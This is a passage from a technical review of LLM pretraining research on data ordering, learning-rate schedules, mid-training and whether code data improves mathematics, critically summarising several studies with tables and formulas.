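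Such tests show which data are useful late in training, but not whether late is the best time to use them, because no run used the same tokens earlier.

### Advanced data last or valuable data last

The reasons developers give for mid-training have little to do with teaching prerequisites first. Olmo 3's team saved small, valuable sources for mid-training because these sources would have little effect in the main stage. One set of synthetic mathematics problems has 1.14 billion tokens, which is 0.02% of the main mixture but 1.1% of the mid-training mixture. The team also held back question-and-answer data because it affects test scores so strongly that the other sources would be hard to judge.

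The material doesn't clearly progress from basic to advanced either. Olmo 3's main stage contains more than 850 billion tokens of academic documents, over eight times as many tokens as the whole mid-training stage. The largest mathematics source in mid-training was designed to improve scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The model therefore trains on many research papers before it gets most of its training in school arithmetic.

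Putting advanced data after basic data makes sense if the basic text makes the advanced text easier to learn. A simpler reason to change the mixture is that a model retains recent text better, as in the earlier encyclopedia example, so valuable data should come last. If mid-training works for this second reason, its success supports the curriculum claim but not the transfer claim.

### Why a falling learning rate wastes late data

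Saving the best text for last conflicts with another standard practice, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, because the model then makes its smallest updates on the best text. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. A small classifier scored each page's quality by how closely it resembled instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. High quality here means clear and useful, so these runs don't test sorting from easy to hard.

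With a constant learning rate, the sorted run ended with a much lower loss than the shuffled one. Adding a decay after the constant phase removed most of that advantage, and a longer decay or a lower final learning rate reduced it further. The loss was measured on high-quality text, which resembles what the sorted run trained on last, so recency probably explains a good part of the advantage.

The conflict arises because a lower learning rate shrinks the whole correction, including both the noise from the particular passages in a batch and the useful part that would lower the loss on text in general. In these runs, the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001. It was at about 30% of its peak halfway through the decay and below 6% for the last tenth.

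Learning rate decay helps a lot with shuffled text, so leaving it out isn't a good solution. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

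Luo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a milder decay, to about a third of the peak instead of almost zero. The second was to keep the rate constant and average the weights of the last six checkpoints. The noise in different checkpoints partly cancels out in the average, while the model still takes full-sized steps on the best text. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was:

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted by quality |
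|---|---|---|
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.1% | 49.7% |
| Constant, then decay | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.9% | 51.0% |

Averaging alone therefore gained only 0.4 points over the best shuffled run, a small gain given that scores on one benchmark, the harder version of ARC, ranged from 36% to 42% between runs. Luo and colleagues did better by combining sorted data with both remedies, a milder decay and averaged checkpoints. They report a gain of 1.64%, apparently in percentage points, over shuffling with the standard decay.

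Another experiment trained in two stages, first on ordinary web text and then on better text. With averaged checkpoints, sorting the text in both stages gained 1.2 points over the usual recipe, but sorting only the better text gained nothing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on the worst pages early, when the model still has time to forget them. If so, explaining the gain doesn't require assuming that earlier text prepares the model to learn from later text.

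The results for interleaved schedules in the sorting experiments fit this account. When the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, Luo and colleagues found that ordering the data from low to high quality three times in a row worked better than doing so once over the whole run, because some of the high-quality text came early. It still worked worse than shuffling the data. With a constant learning rate, the single ordering worked best.

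Developers may also have less need to lower the learning rate if they plan to train the model further. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) found that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining.

### Scheduling the data and the learning rate together

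*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) applies the same idea to mid-training. The researchers fixed the total number of tokens and the number of valuable tokens, then varied when the valuable ones entered. Suppose the valuable data make up a share $\alpha$ of $T$ steps, and a share $\gamma$ of each batch at the end. If that share jumps from zero to $\gamma$ and stays there, the valuable data must enter at step

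$$\tau = T\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right).$$

If the share rises in a straight line from zero to $\gamma$, it averages only $\gamma/2$ during the rise, which therefore has to last twice as long:

$$\tau = T\left(1 - \frac{2\alpha}{\gamma}\right).$$

The table shows the starting points this gives for 100 steps and a 10% budget of mathematics. The third column is the average learning rate while the model trains on the mathematics, assuming the rate falls linearly to zero over the 100 steps.

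| How the mathematics enters | First step with mathematics | Average rate, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 90 | 5% |
| Half mathematics, half web text | 80 | 10% |
| Straight-line rise to one half | 60 | 13% |

Under this decay, spreading the mathematics out at least doubles the size of the corrections it produces. With a constant learning rate, the mathematics gets the same rate in all three schedules, so starting it earlier only gives the model more time to forget it.

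The results of over 250 runs fit this reasoning. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on 21 billion more, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this period, mixing mathematics with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the rate stayed constant, saving it for the end was best. The result of a curriculum experiment can therefore depend on the learning rate schedule, even when the text is the same.

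The best schedules kept the learning rate high when mathematics entered the mixture and lowered it only near the end. For the main model, the best decay covered the last 40% of the period with mathematics when the switch was sudden, and the last 20% when the rise was gradual. In the 100-step example, the decay would start at step 96 for pure mathematics and at step 92 for both of the other schedules. The pattern also held when code replaced mathematics, and in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. All these results are for loss on the valuable data, and the experiments don't show how much the choice of schedule affects benchmark scores.

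The learning rate also helps to explain a surprising result in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026). Developers often replay general web text while training a model on a target domain, so that it doesn't forget what it learned before. Kotha and Liang found that replay also improved performance on the target domain. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens from the target domain. In the mid-training experiment, a schedule without replay would have needed 1.85 times as much mathematics data to reach the same loss on mathematics. The figure was 1.53 for code and 2.06 for instructions.

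This is not clear evidence of transfer from web text to mathematics, because replay also changes when the model reads the mathematics. Even if the model reads the 4 million tokens ten times, they fill only 1% of the run, while the learning rate fell over the last 10%. Without replay, the model therefore reads all of the mathematics at a very low rate. Mixing in web text makes this stage start earlier, when the rate is higher. Replay may also help in other ways, such as reducing overfitting to a tiny, repeated dataset.

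Kotha and Liang found that replay no longer helped with code if the model had trained on three quarters of the code during the earlier stage. In larger tests with Llama 3.1 8B, replay during fine-tuning raised the success rate in web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

A smaller comparison from the Chinese video company Bilibili is consistent with the October study. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined two learning-rate schedules with two data schedules. The learning rate either fell along a cosine curve or stayed constant until the last 10% of training, and the share of curated text either stayed the same or rose over that last 10%. The constant rate combined with the late rise in curated text gave the best average score, 38.1. With the cosine schedule, the late rise made the score slightly worse.

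Li and colleagues suspect that a model needs time to adapt to new data and that the cosine schedule leaves too low a learning rate for this. That is plausible, because a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak rate has already fallen to 12% of the peak when the last tenth of training begins, whereas the other schedule is still at its peak.

Their report also shows that a late change of data can easily inflate benchmark scores. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained two models for 50,000 more steps with the same settings, except that 7% of one model's data was instruction data.

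| Benchmark | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| ARC, easy version | 61.6 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HellaSwag | 63.2 | 57.8 |

The instruction data probably taught the model how to answer test questions, since a 17-point gain on elementary science questions is hard to explain by new knowledge of science. Benchmark gains after mid-training may therefore reflect the format of the new data as well as what the model learned about mathematics or science.

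### Where in training a model retains the most

If late data suffer from a low learning rate and early data from forgetting, the best place should lie somewhere in between. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found a way to locate it. They train a model on shuffled text, freeze the finished model, and measure its loss on every training batch in the original order:

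$$\mathcal{L}_{re}(t) = \mathcal{L}(B_t;\,\theta_T),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ are the final weights. An ordinary training curve shows the loss on each batch before the model learns from it. The re-evaluation curve shows how well the finished model still predicts that batch. Since the text is shuffled, a dip in the curve marks a period from which the model retained more.

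To test whether valuable data should be placed in the dip, they trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each. Five billion of these tokens came from a mixture with 30% code from GitHub, and the rest contained no GitHub code. They trained ten models for each of three learning-rate schedules, with the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run for each model. Under all three schedules, the final loss on code-rich text was lowest when that text was placed in the tenth where the re-evaluation curve was lowest.

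The best time to add the most valuable data depended on the learning rate schedule, and was not always the end of training. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best time was before the drop, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly after it. When the learning rate fell in a straight line to zero, the last tenth of training was the best tenth, but data placed at the very end helped less. A developer with only a small amount of valuable data should therefore place it slightly before the end.

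The researchers can also predict the curve without training a model first. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The contribution of the update at step $i$ to the final weights is therefore

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shrinking. The first factor is small when the learning rate is low, and the product is small when many steps follow. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, $c_i$ is roughly proportional to

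$$(1-x)\,e^{-(1-x)^2/2\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T},$$

where $x$ is the completed share of training and $\eta$ is the peak rate. This is largest at $x = 1-\sqrt{\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.01$, the best place is 90% of the way through training, and with $\tau = 0.1$ it is 68%. The full prediction adds a correction that gives less weight to early updates, because the model changes so much after them, and this moves the best place later.

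Bergsma and colleagues used the method on a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. They continued its pretraining with a learning rate that fell to zero. Placing the high-quality data in the middle of this stage worked better than placing it at the end, for all three peak learning rates they tried. They also think the curve explains why Llama 3 405B did not improve on GSM8K after training on the GSM8K training set at the very end.

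The placement experiments are the best evidence here that the timing of data can matter even when one subject isn't a prerequisite for another. The re-evaluation curve comes from shuffled text and contains no information about whether code is basic or advanced. If the model had needed long training on ordinary language before it could learn from code, the best place for code should have been later than the curve predicted. It was not later in these tests, but they divided the run only into tenths, and a mixture with 30% code is not really an advanced subject.

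### A theory in which good data are clean data

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data*, derived the benefit of late placement mathematically. In their simplified model, the learner fits a linear function, and good data differ from bad data only in having less random error in the answers. The excess loss after training time $T$ is approximately

$$T^{-s} + \eta\int_0^T K(T-t)\,\frac{\sigma^2(t)}{b(t)}\,dt, \qquad K(u) = (u+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)}.$$

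The first term is what the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks with more training. The second is accumulated noise, where $\sigma^2(t)$ is the error in the data at time $t$ and $b(t)$ is the batch size. The constants $s$ and $\beta$ describe the task. The function $K$ gives older noise less weight. With $\beta = 2$, noise from 99 units of time before the end counts a thousandth as much as noise from the last moment.

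With a constant batch size, the cleanest data should therefore come last, so that noise from the bad data has time to fade and little new noise replaces it. No skill in this model depends on another, so this reason for mid-training would apply even if mathematics and web text had nothing in common.

Placing clean data late in training can lose its advantage if the batch size grows towards the end. A larger batch averages out more noise, much as a lower learning rate does, so clean data are no longer needed to reduce it. According to the theory, however, smaller batches work better for clean data on tasks where noise is the main problem. If the clean data have a quarter of the error variance of the other data, batches a quarter of the size give four times as many updates from the same number of tokens, with no more noise in each update.

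Zhu and colleagues turned this into a mid-training recipe that reduces the batch size when the curated data begin, keeps it low for a while, and then raises it. A mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, mid-trained on 108 billion tokens, scored on average 1.7 points higher with this recipe than with a constant learning rate and a final decay, and 3.0 points higher than with a cosine decay. On public data, the recipe beat the strongest alternative by 3.3 points for a 600-million-parameter model and by 5.3 points for a mixture-of-experts model. These comparisons test how to train on curated data once they are introduced, but not whether they should be introduced late.

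### Reasoning data from the start

Some researchers argue that developers introduce reasoning data too late. These data are problems with worked solutions, often long ones, and developers have mostly used them in mid-training or in post-training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that gets no reasoning data during pretraining can catch up with one that does.

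The researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline was trained only on general text, which already included mathematics and code. For the other models, reasoning data made up 20% of the mixture throughout pretraining. This data came from a large and varied collection, a smaller one of higher quality, or both. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on high-quality reasoning data. The two columns of scores come from different tests, and the tests used after fine-tuning are harder.

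| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, but twice as much fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the fine-tuning did not close the gap. After reinforcement learning, which trains models on problems with checkable answers, the model trained on both collections scored 56.7 and the baseline scored 37.9. Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't fully make up for a lack of reasoning data early on.

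The experiment shows that a lot of reasoning data in pretraining helps, but it is weaker evidence about timing. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, 20% of a trillion. At an average of 5,000 tokens each, the 4.8 million fine-tuning examples would add only 24 billion, so even doubling the fine-tuning would leave the baseline with far less reasoning data. Akter and colleagues did not test putting the same 200 billion tokens at the end of pretraining, so their results don't show that developers should move reasoning data from mid-training to the start.

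Some of the gap may also come from the baseline getting worse. Its average score on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro fell from 47% after pretraining to 39% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The test format changed between the two measurements, so the drop may reflect trouble with the format as much as a loss of knowledge. It is also unclear whether variety made the large collection better. The small one had only 1.2 million examples, so the model must have read them many times to fill 200 billion tokens.

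*Physics of Language Models* (2026) supports the advice to start early. It reports that short post-training could not add missing retrieval and reasoning skills to a pretrained model, and that fine-tuning the whole model worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining. This suggests that the model can still learn these skills, but that post-training is usually too short to teach them. The paper recommends mixing in reasoning examples early in pretraining and keeping them through mid-training and post-training.

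Kotha and Liang's experiments come closer to a fair test of timing because they kept the number of distinct target tokens fixed. The baseline saved all the target data for the end and used no replay. Compared with that, the best schedule that also used some target data early was equivalent to having 2.49 times as much target data for mathematics and 4.80 times as much for instructions, while replay alone was equivalent to having 1.85 and 2.06 times as much. For code, using some of the target data early added nothing. The models were tiny and the target data were not long reasoning examples, but the results suggest that scarce data may be best spread over both stages, and that the best schedule differs between domains.

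## Whether code and mathematics data improve other abilities

Akter and colleagues added worked problems to pretraining and then tested their models on problems, so their gains are weak evidence of transfer between domains. Code allows a better test, because researchers can check whether training a model on more code improves abilities other than programming. The question matters to developers because code makes up a substantial share of pretraining text. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at typically 10% to 30% for a general-purpose model. Programs break a task into explicit steps and track the values of variables, which could plausibly help a model with logic or mathematics. Studies have reached conflicting conclusions, but they also differ in what they count as code and in what text they use in its place when training models without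 code.

### Early results in favour of code

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python programs. They compared it with PanGu 2.6B and PanGu 13B, which other researchers had trained on text alone.

| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
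|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| Law | 27.0% | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| Science | 45.9% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Analogies | 32.2% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Judging whether code answers a question | 47.0% | 46.9% | 50.5% |
| Writing code (similarity to a correct program) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

The model with code beat a text-only model five times its size on five of the six tests. Two of those five were about code, and its lead on the other three was at most 1.7 percentage points. The larger model was also a weak baseline, since it did no better than the small text-only model on law and slightly worse on science. The logic scores are consistent with a test of only 22 questions, on which the three models would have got 8, 10 and 9 right.

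Ma and colleagues added the code to the text, so their model with code also trained on more data. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) puts the totals at about 42 billion tokens for the model with code and 26.5 billion for the models without it, and notes differences in the architecture and optimizer settings. Some of the gain could therefore come from longer training, and adding more Chinese text instead of code might have produced it too. Ma and colleagues reported almost no negative transfer, but the score on one reading-comprehension test fell from 15.3 to 8.7 when they added code.

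Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The share of code ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rest was ordinary text. The table shows percentage changes relative to the model trained without code, so if that model averaged 50%, a gain of 3.4% would be 1.7 percentage points.

| Share of code | Reasoning in natural language | World knowledge |
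|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | About the same as at 25% | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

The advice that about a quarter of the training text should be code comes from this experiment. Of the six shares tested, 25% was the best for reasoning, but the gain was small, and the models already knew fewer facts at that share. The experiment didn't test any share between 0% and 25%, so the best share could well be lower.

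Their headline gains are larger and come from models trained in two stages. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens that were half code, then 200 billion that were 90% text. It beat a text-only model trained on 400 billion tokens by 8.2% on reasoning and 4.1% on world knowledge, despite training on 30% less text. The single-stage model, with roughly the same overall share of code, had lost world knowledge, so the two-stage gain may be partly due to ending with mostly text. The same pattern held at 2.8 billion parameters.

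Neither study had a category for mathematics. Both measured reasoning mainly through questions in ordinary language, so a later finding that code lowers mathematics scores wouldn't directly contradict them.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Petty and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison. In one, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens and code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the other, the text stayed at 132 billion tokens and code came on top. For a share of code $m$, the total is then

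$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m},$$

so a mixture with 50% code has 264 billion tokens. They also trained text-only models on these larger totals, to separate the effect of code from that of more data. The models had 374 million parameters, and each mixture had five runs with different random seeds.

Code helped most with tasks whose answers look like code. In one task, the model has to turn "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a logical formula that states who ate what. The test sentences combine familiar parts in new ways, for example by attaching "on the mat" to the subject when the model had only seen such phrases attached to objects. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 14.7 points between no code and all code when the total amount of training data is fixed, and by 16.5 points when code is added to the existing data. The share of answers with balanced brackets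 hardly changed, so the models must have got better at working out who did what, rather than at closing brackets.

Multiple-choice arithmetic improved too, especially with longer numbers. With a fixed total, it peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall.

Other tasks got worse as the share of code rose:

- turning active sentences into passive ones
- finding the shared meaning of words such as "pyre" and "antipyretic"
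- working out that "sharks never attack anybody" means "no" in reply to "aren't you afraid?"
- general knowledge, and reasoning about imaginary situations

These losses also appeared when code was added without reducing the amount of ordinary text, so a shortage of text can't explain them. The code must have interfered with what the models learned from the text, perhaps because such small models have limited capacity to learn both.

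Across the non-code tasks in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests, training on code mainly made the results more uneven. On multiple-choice tasks, when the total amount of training data was fixed, the spread of the effects and the gains on the most improved quarter of tasks were larger than chance would explain, but the average effect was not. Petty and colleagues summarize their results more strongly, saying that code tends to improve performance overall.

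*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports a similar split for mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code scored higher on science and social reasoning but lower on physical common sense. On several benchmarks, whether more code helped or hurt depended on model size.

### Removing code or mathematics from a large corpus

Zhao and colleagues assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven domains: web pages, code, text mixed with code, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They trained separate models from scratch on all of it, on everything except code, and on everything except mathematics. When they removed a domain, they increased the others proportionally to keep the total number of training tokens the same.

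They list 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 49 million sequences. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, that would be about 400 billion tokens, a small part of the corpus.

Their main model is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts, or separate blocks of weights. They repeated the experiment on four other models, two of them dense, meaning that they use all their weights for every token. These are the overall mathematics scores for the four:

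| Model | All data | Without code | Without mathematics | Loss from including code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 36.20 | 38.52 | 17.71 | 6% |
| 16 experts | 31.60 | 32.91 | 15.99 | 4% |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 45.13 | 46.56 | 26.71 | 3% |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 20.08 | 25.11 | 9.66 | 20% |

Removing mathematics roughly halved the score in most of the models, while removing code raised it slightly in all of them. The 20% in the last row is doubtful. On the seven tests the paper's table lists for that model, the averages are 24.1 with code and 25.4 without, so the rest of the gap must come from tests the table omits or from a mistake.

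Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their main model scores 14.38% lower, on average across the mathematics tests, when trained with code than without it. They give neither a formula nor the raw scores. The figure can't be the plain average of the seven changes they list for single tests, which would be a loss of 23.8%. Elsewhere they define an overall score as the average of the scores on each test, so the 14.38% is most likely the relative gap between two such averages. That gap would be five or six points if the main model scored about as well as the one with 32 experts.

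Relative changes also look large on tests where all the models score poorly. The largest listed loss is 71.53%, on Minerva-Math. On the same test, the model with 32 experts scored 9.9 with code and 13.6 without, a gap of 3.7 points.

The results only partly support the claim that code most harms performance on difficult mathematics. On a 500-question version of MATH, a set of competition problems, all four other models scored 3 to 7 points higher without code. On the harder OlympiadBench, where the main model lost 47.16%, all four scored slightly higher with code.

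The effects of mathematics on programming are even less stable. In the main model, including mathematics raised scores by 37.11% on CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and by 11.26% on the similar LiveCodeBench. It lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a short program will do, and by 6.12% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. But in the other four models, including mathematics raised every CruxEval score and lowered three of the four LiveCodeBench scores. The CodeForces score rose in one of these models, fell in another, and was 1.17 either way in the other two, which had probably solved almost nothing.

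Zhao and colleagues say these models show the same overall pattern, but only the broadest results do. The table of scores also seems to contain errors, since the overall results outside mathematics are identical for the models with 16 and 32 experts. The cross-domain effect that held up best is that code data slightly lowered average mathematics scores, but without repeated runs, it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

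### What counts as code

Zhao and colleagues defined code strictly. Their code domain consists of programs from GitHub, without comments or explanations, and more than 60% of each file has to be actual code. They put notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and web-page markup in a separate domain for text mixed with code, which they kept in the training text when they removed the code domain.

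Their models without code therefore still learned some programming. The one with 32 experts solved 17.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 47.0% when it had the full data. In Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment, the model without code scored zero on programming. Their experiment therefore measured the effect of introducing code, while the other study measured the effect of adding more code to training data that already contained a good deal of it. The results could both be right if the first few billion tokens of code teach most of what is useful for other abilities.

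The earlier studies also counted more kinds of text as code. Aryabumi and colleagues' main code dataset was 20% markup, such as Markdown and HTML, which often contains ordinary prose. They tested how much this matters by training models on code alone and replacing part of it:

| What replaced some of the code | Share replaced | Reasoning in natural language | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | 20% | +2.8% | −15.7% |
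| GitHub issues, question-and-answer threads and notebooks | 15% | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| Synthetic programming problems with verified solutions | 10% | +9.0% | +44.9% |

The first two rows support Zhao and colleagues' view that explanations around code improve reasoning more than code itself does. But almost any prose might have helped a model trained only on code, because such a model has much to learn about ordinary language. The last row is harder to reconcile with their view, because the synthetic data were valuable mostly for their quality and improved both abilities at once.

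Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that mixed text better explains the gains that others credited to code. Their experiments don't test this, because they never removed the mixed text. Testing it would require removing the notebooks and question-and-answer pages while keeping the programs, then checking whether reasoning got worse.

### What replaces the missing text

What replaces the code matters at least as much as how code is defined. When Zhao and colleagues removed code, the share of every other domain grew proportionally, including mathematics. If code was 20% of the mixture, the model without code trained on a quarter more mathematics, which very likely improved its mathematical ability.

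Data that teach something useful can therefore appear harmful in a fixed-budget comparison. Suppose that for learning mathematics, a token of code is worth 0.1 tokens of mathematics and a token of other text is worth 0.02. The full mixture has 200 billion tokens of code, 100 billion of mathematics and 700 billion of other text. It is worth $100 + 0.1 \times 200 + 0.02 \times 700 = 134$ billion tokens of mathematics. The table compares the full mixture with three ways of removing the code.

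| Training run | Tokens of mathematics | Total worth for mathematics | Code appears to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 100 billion | 134 billion | |
| Code removed, nothing added | 100 billion | 114 billion | Help |
| Code replaced with other text | 100 billion | 118 billion | Help |
| Code replaced with everything else in proportion | 125 billion | 142.5 billion | Harm |

A token of code is worth the same in every row. If that value is $t$ and an average token of the replacement is worth $r$, replacing $C$ tokens of code changes the total by $C(r-t)$. The total rises whenever $t$ is smaller than $r$, so code looks harmful even if $t$ is well above zero. In the last row, an eighth of the replacement is mathematics, so $r$ is about 0.14.

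Ma and colleagues' design resembles the second row, since their text-only models were trained on less data. Aryabumi and colleagues' design resembles the third, because ordinary text replaced code. Petty and colleagues' comparison with a fixed total also resembles the third. Zhao and colleagues used the design in the fourth row. The results of these studies conflict roughly as one would expect if code helps a little with mathematics, more than web text but much less than mathematics data.

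This explanation doesn't cover the language tasks that got worse in Petty and colleagues' models when code was added without removing other data. Those declines look like real interference. Zhao and colleagues' result could include some interference as well. An experiment that replaced code with web pages alone, and kept the amounts of mathematics and mixed text fixed, could test this.

For a developer with a fixed budget, though, the fourth row may be the most relevant comparison. Adding mathematics text improves a model's mathematics more than adding code does, but if the good mathematics text has run out and the alternative is more web pages, code may be the better choice.

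Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, found that the same data source helped in one mixture and hurt in another. Ordinary Python code made up 70% of every model's training data. The other 30% was split between programming instructions with answers and 12 kinds of synthetic exercise, such as searching, planning and tracing a program. After the same fine-tuning, each model attempted each of the 164 HumanEval problems 20 times. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at least once.

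| Synthetic exercises, as a share of the 30% | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5% |
| 25% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 20.7% |
| 75% | 18.9% |
| 100% | 15.9% |

A model trained only on ordinary Python solved 16.5%. The exercises seem to help in small amounts, but a slice made up entirely of them was no better than more Python. The gain at 25% is about five problems, so the best share is uncertain. The instructions also came from the dataset that Rubin used for fine-tuning, which gave them an advantage.

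Rubin's models improved at 10 of the 12 exercises with more training on them, so progress on the exercises was a poor guide to their value for programming. An automatic method that relied on such progress, favouring whichever data would lower the loss fastest, cut the instructions to less than 5% of the slice within 5,000 steps. Its models ended 2.4 to 11 points behind comparable models with fixed mixtures.

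*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) points to a more positive relationship between code and mathematics. The study fitted a formula to the scores and training mixtures of 52 open models and found that combining the two domains was associated with better results than their separate effects would predict. On HumanEval, the estimated benefit of mathematics was nearly three times that of code itself, which is hard to believe as a causal effect. Mixtures with more mathematics probably differ in other ways too, and Hamidieh and colleagues treat the estimates as associations.

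### Structured solutions and the routing of experts

If code helps because it is organised into steps, mathematics text organised in the same way might help more. To find such text, Zhao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of loosely written web text. They then ran it on their mathematics data and kept the passages it rated as code-like. A typical passage states a problem, divides the solution into numbered steps and checks the answer. These passages replaced part of the other mathematics text, so the total amount of mathematics didn't change.

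| Test | Change with more structured passages |
|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | +47.78% |
| College Math | +30.05% |
| MATH | +23.17% |
| MathBench | +14.51% |
| CMath, elementary school problems | −2.00% |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | −6.29% |

The overall mathematics score rose by 17.56%, and programming scores fell by only about 1%. This experiment is better than removing code in one respect, because both models' training data had the same share of each domain. It shows that the kind of mathematics text matters a great deal.

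It is less certain that the structure itself was responsible. The selected passages averaged 2,821 in length, compared with 531 for the mathematics text that Zhao and colleagues used as a reference, and they had more steps per solution. A comparison with equally long solutions in ordinary paragraphs would have shown whether models benefit from the layout or from longer, more complete solutions. The classifier's 97% accuracy doesn't help answer this, because it is for separating code from web text, not good mathematics from bad. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one amount of replacement.

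They then looked inside the main model to see which experts it used. For each token, a small part of the network called the router chooses a few experts to process it. Zhao and colleagues recorded how often each expert was active on mathematics, programming and general questions, and compared the models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

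Here $P$ and $Q$ are the proportions in which two models use their experts, and $D$ measures how far one set of proportions is from another. The result is zero if the two models use their experts in the same proportions, and largest if they have no active expert in common.

Removing code changed the routing of programming questions a lot and the routing of mathematics questions to some extent. Removing mathematics also changed the routing of mathematics questions. Removing the structured passages had a smaller and more diffuse effect. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that code and mathematics are linked inside the model, while structured passages improve reasoning without disturbing the division of labour.

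The evidence for that is weak. Experts have no fixed roles before training, so the expert that handles equations in one model may handle something else in another, even if both were trained on the same text. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much routing differs between two runs on identical data, so we can't judge how much of the other differences is due to the data. We also can't tell from a change in routing whether the model got better or worse at mathematics.

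### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Transfer between domains also occurs in reinforcement learning, where it seems to depend on what the model learned in pretraining. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. Mathematics, programming and science improved even when the problems came from another domain, whereas logic puzzles, predicting what programs do and questions about tables improved mainly with training on the same kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered the first three domains much better, so training on almost any domain could bring out what the model already knew. They didn't measure that coverage, and difficulty may also matter, since scores on easier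 tests within mathematics and programming rose more than scores on harder ones. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar result for logic, where accuracy reached about 97% after training on logic problems but stayed near 30% after training on mathematics or science. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied the pretraining data directly and found that reinforcement learning added most when the model had already seen some hard problems, and less when pretraining had covered them thoroughly. Even good coverage doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle solving but made programming worse, and when Cheng and colleagues used only harder mathematics problems, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, was 73.1% instead of 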